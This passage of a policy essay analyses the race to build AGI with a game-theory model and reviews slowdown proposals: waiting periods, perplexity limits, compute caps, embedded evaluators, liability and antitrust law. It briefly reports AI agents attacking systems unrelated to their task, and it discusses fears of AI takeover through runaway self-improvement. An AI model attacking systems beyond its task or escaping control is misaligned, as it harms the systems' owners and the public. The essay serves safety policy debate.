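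Each country either holds back or accelerates by taking less care. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

Against a rival that holds back, accelerating raises a country's expected reward by

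(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*).

The outcome depends on whether this gain is larger than *c*. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 30 per cent, so the gain is 12. The table shows what each country can expect if the shared cost is 5 or 20.

| Choices | Shared cost of 5 | Shared cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 each | 70 each |
| Only one accelerates | 77 for that country, 53 for the other | 62 for that country, 38 for the other |
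| Both accelerate | 65 each | 50 each |

With a shared cost of 5, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 65, when they could have had 70 by both holding back. Proof that the rival is holding back wouldn't help, because a country would still get 77 by accelerating and only 70 by holding back.

With a shared cost of 20, a country that is sure its rival will hold back prefers to hold back too, because it gets 70 by holding back and 62 by accelerating. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it will also accelerate. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The confidence each country needs in order to hold back equals the gain from accelerating, before subtracting the shared cost, divided by the shared cost. In this example, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent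 likely to do the same.

In a coordination game, inspections and an agreed starting date may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rewards themselves have to change. With a shared cost of 5, a fine of 8 for accelerating would turn the dilemma into a coordination game, and a fine above 12 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. Sharing profits could also work. If the winner got 80 and the loser 60, the gain from accelerating would fall from 12 to 4, which is less than the shared cost.

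The model assumes that both sides agree about the danger. If one country thinks the shared harm is 5 and the other thinks it is 20, the first will accelerate, and the second will follow if it expects this. One unworried developer could therefore lead all the others to stop holding back. When Anthropic called for a pause in June 2026, Scientific American quoted a sceptic who said that "Elon Musk would never slow down".

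Restraint may also be harder to maintain as AGI approaches. In a version of the model where countries choose again every round, if one country accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating in every later round. This threat is a weak deterrent if someone is likely to build AGI before the punishment takes effect.

It isn't clear which game AI companies are playing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks they genuinely want to slow down, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026). He also thinks a company that slowed down alone might hand control of the technology's future to one that didn't. In either game, a company would want a rule that binds everyone, so we can't infer from support for such a rule whether inspections alone would work.

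### A waiting period for new models

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

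He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and to let outsiders confirm that they had. He didn't want them to stop training models. He thought slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now that researchers have current models to study.

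*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development more generally. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

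Suppose a company builds a new model every 90 days with help from the previous one. A 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 16 per cent, and probably less, because the older model could keep working in the meantime. If AI later shortened the cycle to 14 days, the same wait could double it. The rule would therefore slow companies most when self-improvement was fastest.

A waiting period would have less effect on races for credit. It would not have stopped OpenAI from setting a model to work on Navier–Stokes a few days into its training, because a theorem about fluids doesn't help anyone build a better model.

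Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work. He thinks it is much easier to call for pacing the frontier than to defend any of the flawed ways of doing it. Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Anthropic's June call for a pause came days after it confidentially filed for a stock-market listing. Scientific American noted that sceptics can read such statements as a business strategy, in which Anthropic draws regulators' attention to the frontier while still racing towards it.

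### What would a limit measure?

In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. In a passage that *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes, he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. OpenAI reported the same day that its agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026).

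In November Pachocki proposed that companies commit not to cross shared capability limits until researchers can better understand and monitor their models. To compare models, he suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. The higher the probability a model gives the correct piece, the lower and better its score. On a natural log scale, a model that always gave the correct piece a 40 per cent chance would score about 0.92, and one that always gave it 47 per cent would score about 0.76.

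Faisal (2026) reports OpenAI's own scores on its log scale in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear below 0.8.

He prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because he thinks companies can game those. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, answered that companies can game perplexity too, and that it doesn't track all of a model's abilities. He also warned that a limit on perplexity could push companies towards post-training, the later stage when they teach a model to carry out tasks. A model can become much more useful, and more dangerous, at that stage without getting better at predicting text. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic would rather use several measures, though the company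 later shared some of its own perplexity scores.

A binding limit would require someone outside the companies to run the test, using the same text for every model and keeping it out of the models' training data. Published scores could also give companies another ranking to compete over. If they raced to reach each new score first, the measure would encourage the behaviour Pachocki wants it to restrain.

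Another option is to limit the computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to disclose regularly how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor to check those disclosures. In one of their examples, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 per cent.

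That shift would reduce the commercial harm, because the company could sell more of what it already has. But it might spend the extra revenue on chips, and a fixed percentage of a larger total could still support a lot of research. The auditor would also have to separate capability research from the safety work that overlaps with it.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so they would use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

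### Promises that one company makes alone

In November, before any law required it, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Constantin reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. According to The Straits Times, the company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

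These steps slowed Anthropic down in a close race, so they are better evidence of restraint than a statement of principle would be. Investors don't seem to have punished the company, since its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. But 14 days is far less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends. Anthropic may be willing to wait that long only if its rivals have to wait too.

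In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. If OpenAI kept this promise, a close race could end in cooperation at the point where several of the patent-race models predict the most effort.

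The weakness is that OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. Its founders distrusted DeepMind and then one another, and people who race because they distrust their rivals will not easily agree that a rival deserves help. If Pachocki is right that no lab has made AI safe enough to continue at full speed, OpenAI could argue that no rival qualifies.

Other promises explicitly allow for competition. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the overall risk had changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. *What’s Happening Now* describes a newer version in which Anthropic promises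 to match rivals' safety efforts but is "significantly less constrained".

A conditional promise makes sense in a coordination game, where nobody wants to be the only one holding back. But if every company promises only to match the others, they can all keep their promises at a low standard as easily as at a high one. They also need to know what their rivals are doing, or a false rumour of a careless release could lead several of them to lower their own standards.

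Amodei thinks a company can raise safety standards by example, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Amodei writes that once a few have done so, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Competition for prestige and talent would then encourage companies to be more careful.

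Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but argues that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards.

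### Evaluators inside the company

Most of these promises are hard to check from outside. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators' job is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

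Embedded evaluators could confirm to rivals that a company had slowed down, which is what players in a coordination game need to know. They could also discover a dangerous internal model long before its release. But they can't order a company to stop, and they help rivals trust each other only if every serious competitor lets them in.

Like the warnings in Ding's model, evaluators' findings could also prompt a rival to hurry. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. Evaluators could reduce this danger by confirming that a company is within an agreed limit without revealing how its methods work.

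### Making developers pay for harm

Liability can slow a developer even if no one limits how fast it may go. In the first section's example, a developer took less care because winning was worth $1 billion and it expected to pay for only 5 per cent of a $50 billion disaster. It would have taken more care if it had expected to pay for more than 20 per cent, or $10 billion. That threshold is the same whether the $1 billion comes from sales or prestige, but it rises with the size of the prize. If winning were worth $2 billion, the developer would have to expect to pay for more than 40 per cent.

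A company can't pay more than it has. If the developer in the example were worth only $5 billion, bankruptcy would limit its share of the damage to 10 per cent, so it would still take less care. Lawmakers could require it to buy insurance, which would give the insurer a reason to inspect its work. But no insurer could cover a global catastrophe, and the courts might not survive one to award damages.

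Victims may also struggle to prove that a company was at fault. American negligence law usually asks whether a company took reasonable care, and courts often look at what others in the industry do. If all the leading developers rush their tests, a court may consider that reasonable.

Amodei wants new safety laws to leave existing liability in place, so that a company could not escape blame just by showing it had followed the rules. He doesn't think liability alone is enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points and adds that the incentives liability creates "do not line up" with what safety requires.

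### When slowing down together is illegal

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree among themselves to slow down. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better models could deny customers improvements and protect the leaders from smaller rivals. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

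A concern for safety may not be much of a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors can't justify such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. An agreement on how to test models would probably be easier to defend than one on how fast to build them.

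A company can lawfully slow down by itself, and others can independently decide to do the same. Competitors can also jointly ask Congress for a law that would slow them all, which makes legislation the safer route to a common limit.

An American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. He also welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments could use a hotline to warn each other about an accident, but it would not let either check how fast the other was developing AI.
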